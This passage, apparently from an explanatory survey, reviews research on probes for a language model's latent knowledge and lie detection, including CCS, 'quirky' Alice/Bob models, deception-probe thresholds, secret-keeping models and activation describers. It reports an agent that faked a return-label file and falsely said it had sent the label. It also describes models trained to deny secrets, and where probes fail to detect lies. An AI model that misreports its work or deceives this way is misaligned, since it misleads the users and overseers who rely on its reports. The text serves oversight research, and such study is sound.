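| Negative | shed | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.1 and 0.9 |

Both probes have a loss of 0.01 on every review, but the word probe gets the sentiment right only half the time. With labels, we could immediately tell the two probes apart.

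The proof leaves open whether a linear probe can express such a rule. The random word is the same in both texts of a pair, so the hidden state would have to encode the combination of word and label. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, by adding "Banana" or "Shed" to the prompts and training each probe from 50 random starting points. CCS's accuracy at classifying sentiment fell to chance, and many of the probes identified the random word perfectly.

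In a more realistic version, each prompt included a remark that Alice thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. CCS then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The prompt encouraged this by describing Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and in a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was equally clear only with even more emphatic wording. But when the prompt in a further experiment described only Alice's general views, nearly half of the CCS probes still predicted her opinion on the relevant topic.

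These results bring back the worry that CCS may find what most people believe instead of what is true. Whether most people believe a statement also flips when the statement is negated, so it satisfies CCS's consistency condition as well as truth does. Farquhar and colleagues expect other unsupervised methods to have the same difficulty separating a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

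The logic may also contribute little. Farquhar and colleagues cite an estimate by Scott Emmons that a simpler method is 97% to 98% as effective. This method subtracts one state in each pair from the other and finds the direction in which the differences vary most. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference, the wording of the answer, but the next most prominent difference may not reflect knowledge.

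### Models that give wrong answers for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models for testing transfer directly. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 sets of questions, for a total of 96. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it named Bob. For example, when the prompt for an addition problem names Bob, the model accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

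The main test trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates a situation in which people can check only easy, honest answers. Mallen and colleagues measured how much of the available improvement a probe recovers:

(AUC − AUC_floor) / (AUC_ceiling − AUC_floor)

A probe trained to predict Bob's answers had an average AUC of 0.53, which serves as the floor. A probe trained on correct labels for Alice had an AUC of 0.87, which serves as the ceiling. The best method, a logistic regression on pairs like those used in CCS, had an AUC of 0.79 and recovered 75% of the gap between floor and ceiling. When the test questions were not also harder, the best method recovered 89%.

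Probes on the middle layers mostly kept tracking the truth, while some on later layers matched Bob's false answers. We would expect this from the two-dimensional example if a, the trace of the coming answer, grows towards the output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which the probe came close to its best score on the training distribution, which requires no labels for Bob.

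The results for CCS are mixed. When trained on Alice's easy questions, it recovered 54% of the gap and rarely followed the false answers, which partly answers its critics. But its main attraction is that it can also train on questions nobody can label, and when Mallen and colleagues trained it on all the questions, it recovered only 15%. CCS also depended on uniform wording. In Mistral 7B, it recovered 67% with one prompt format and nothing with a mixture of formats, while the supervised probe on the same pairs fell only from 87% to 83%.

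This is good evidence that training a model to give false answers need not remove the truth from its hidden states. But the set-up made the probe's task easier. The model still had to answer Alice correctly, so training favoured keeping the correct answer available. If a model withholds something from everyone, there are no honest examples on that subject.

### Rare lies and false alarms

Anyone monitoring a model with a probe has to choose a threshold, and that step is error-prone. A widely used deception probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work, found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and obtained 73.2% after correcting it. Even a 1% false-alarm rate matters when lies are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 responses are deceptive.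 At the corrected rate, the probe would flag 73 of them along with 99 honest responses, so fewer than half of its alarms would be correct.

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools and then report to the user. One agent could not read the return label it was supposed to forward. It wrote its own text file under the original file name, sent that, and reported that it had sent the printable label.

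To detect such reports, Zhang and colleagues replayed the transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its hidden states rather than on those of the agents that had deceived. Such a probe can use only what GLM-4.7-Flash computes from the transcript, so its success would not show that the agents' hidden states contained anything their text had left out.

### When training, not a prompt, causes the lie

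Most of the evidence for deception probes comes from models that lie because the prompt tells them to. Probes seem to work better on the larger of these models. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found that probes for deceptive arguments did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters but reached 70% to 80% accuracy on models above 7 billion. Cooney and colleagues also found that detection improved with capability across 31 models with up to a trillion parameters.

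They then studied models trained to keep a secret. It is hard to show that such a model is lying, because one that has learned to say the sky is green might represent the sky as green or might have learned only the phrase. Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 reasoning models that mention the secret in their chain of thought but deny it in their answers. One of them treats every user as a woman. It used feminine forms when translating a sentence about going to the bakery into French, but said it did not know the user's gender when asked.

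They compared several detectors, with thresholds set to flag 1% of ordinary responses. One is a probe of Goldowsky-Dill's type, which averages its score over the tokens of the response. Another asks the model "Did you lie?" and probes the state at its yes or no. A third uses no hidden states, only the probabilities of yes and no on 50 unrelated questions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. These are medians over models:

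| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the response | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

On trained lies, the two probes have the same AUC but very different accuracies. If their scores followed normal curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.68. The "Did you lie?" probe comes close to this, but the probe on the response falls far short. Much of the response probe's failure therefore seems to come from a misplaced threshold, and its ranking still contains some information about which responses are lies.

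Training is only part of the cause. When Cooney and colleagues used a prompt instead of training to make a model keep the gender secret, the probe on the response was already near chance, while the "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.85. The response probe apparently fails on this kind of secret whether the model was prompted or trained to keep it, and the "Did you lie?" probe loses accuracy because of the training.

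A language model that read the chain of thought had a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But this detector had an advantage, because Cooney and colleagues kept only responses in which the chain of thought revealed the secret. Their tests are also circular in a way that is hard to avoid, because researchers can confirm that a model believes the opposite of what it says only if they already have some way of detecting the lie. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, but might still be useful alongside other checks.

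### What deception probes respond to

A likely reason for poor transfer is that the training examples teach the probe something other than truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight published probes on models playing characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most of the probes looked good when the false answers followed the character's prompt and the true answers followed the usual assistant prompt. In that setup the prompt alone determines the label, so von Klinski and colleagues also placed both answers after the same character prompt.

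They built further tests in which truth runs against some other property. In the one for compliance, the model has to add 7 and 6 and give the result in square brackets. The correct answer is written "(13)", which breaks the instruction, and the wrong one "[11]", which follows it. These are the AUCs for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B:

| Probe | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Compliance test |
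|---|---|---|---|
| Honest or dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| "Did you lie?" (Cooney) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Paired truthful and dishonest replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first four probes seem to score obedience as truthfulness, at least in this test. That is plausible for the first two because their training examples came from instructions to be honest or dishonest. The "Did you lie?" probe, which held up best on trained secrets, reversed its ranking here.

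Von Klinski and colleagues built the new probe by adding examples in which the instructions require a wrong answer, so that obedience no longer correlated with truth. The probe's perfect score on compliance follows almost directly from this. Its result with the same character prompt is better evidence, but truth and obedience also conflict in that test. Other properties may still mislead the probe. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all the tests for specific properties almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 with the same character prompt.

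Whether a reversed ranking is an error also depends on what counts as a lie. For von Klinski and colleagues, a model lies when it contradicts what it says as an ordinary assistant. If lying instead means contradicting what the character believes, the flat-earther's false answer is sincere and the true one is a lie. Levinstein and Herrmann raised conceptual objections to lie detectors of this kind in 2023, and von Klinski and colleagues regard their own results as concrete evidence for some of those objections.

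When a model refuses to answer, it withholds information without saying anything false. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (Shrivastava and Holtzman, 2025) found that much of the information models refuse to give remains available in their hidden states.

### Predictors that answer in sentences

A probe gives one score for one property, so the researcher has to know what to look for. In 2024, Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, in which a language model receives another model's hidden states and answers questions about them in words. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained models of this kind on a wider range of tasks.

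The describer is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After an early layer, the program adds a recorded state v to the describer's own state h at each placeholder, scaled to the same length:

h' = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

If h is (3, 4), with a length of 5, and v is (0, 10), the new state is (3, 4) + 5 · (0, 1) = (3, 9). The scaling lets the describer accept states of any size.

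Karvonen and colleagues trained the describer on about a million examples. In some, it answered questions about the instructions a model had received, and in others, it answered yes/no questions about a text. In the rest, it had to reconstruct the words before or after the recorded states, a task that requires no human labels.

This training makes the describer's answers harder to interpret, because a describer that can reconstruct the prompt can also answer questions about it by itself. If a state identifies France and the describer is asked for the capital, "Paris" may come from the describer's own weights. Researchers have long had to ask whether a probe has learned the task itself, and the describer is a far more capable probe than earlier ones.

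The best check is to ask about something that the text doesn't contain and the describer cannot know. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The word appeared in neither the prompt nor the training data. They recovered it with the logit lens and similar tools, but also with methods that used only the model's text, so access to hidden states was not essential.

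Karvonen and colleagues used 20 later models of this kind, each with its own word. Their describer had never seen states from a fine-tuned model, and the prompts did not mention the word. The describer named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used internal states. Always guessing the same one of the 20 words would be right 5% of the time, so guessing doesn't easily explain the result. The describer still failed in most cases. On another task, in which models followed hidden instructions, it scored 59% compared with 52%.

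In a separate experiment, the describer received the difference between a fine-tuned model's states and the original model's states for the same prompt. Subtracting the states largely cancels the prompt's contribution, so a correct description is more likely to reflect the fine-tuning. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the describer identified the subject of the training from the difference in states on an innocuous prompt.

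Another direct check would be to ask the describer the same question but give it the states of the original model, or of a model with a different secret. If it still gives the first secret, the answer comes from the describer. If the answer changes to match the new source, it depends on the states, though the describer may still have combined information that the model itself never put together.

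*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model, rather than a separate model to describe its states, and cites evidence that models explain their own computations better than other models do. The persona has direct access to the model's states, but it also shares the model's weights, so it could work out the answer itself from the conversation. A correct report would therefore not by itself show that the answer was already in the states.
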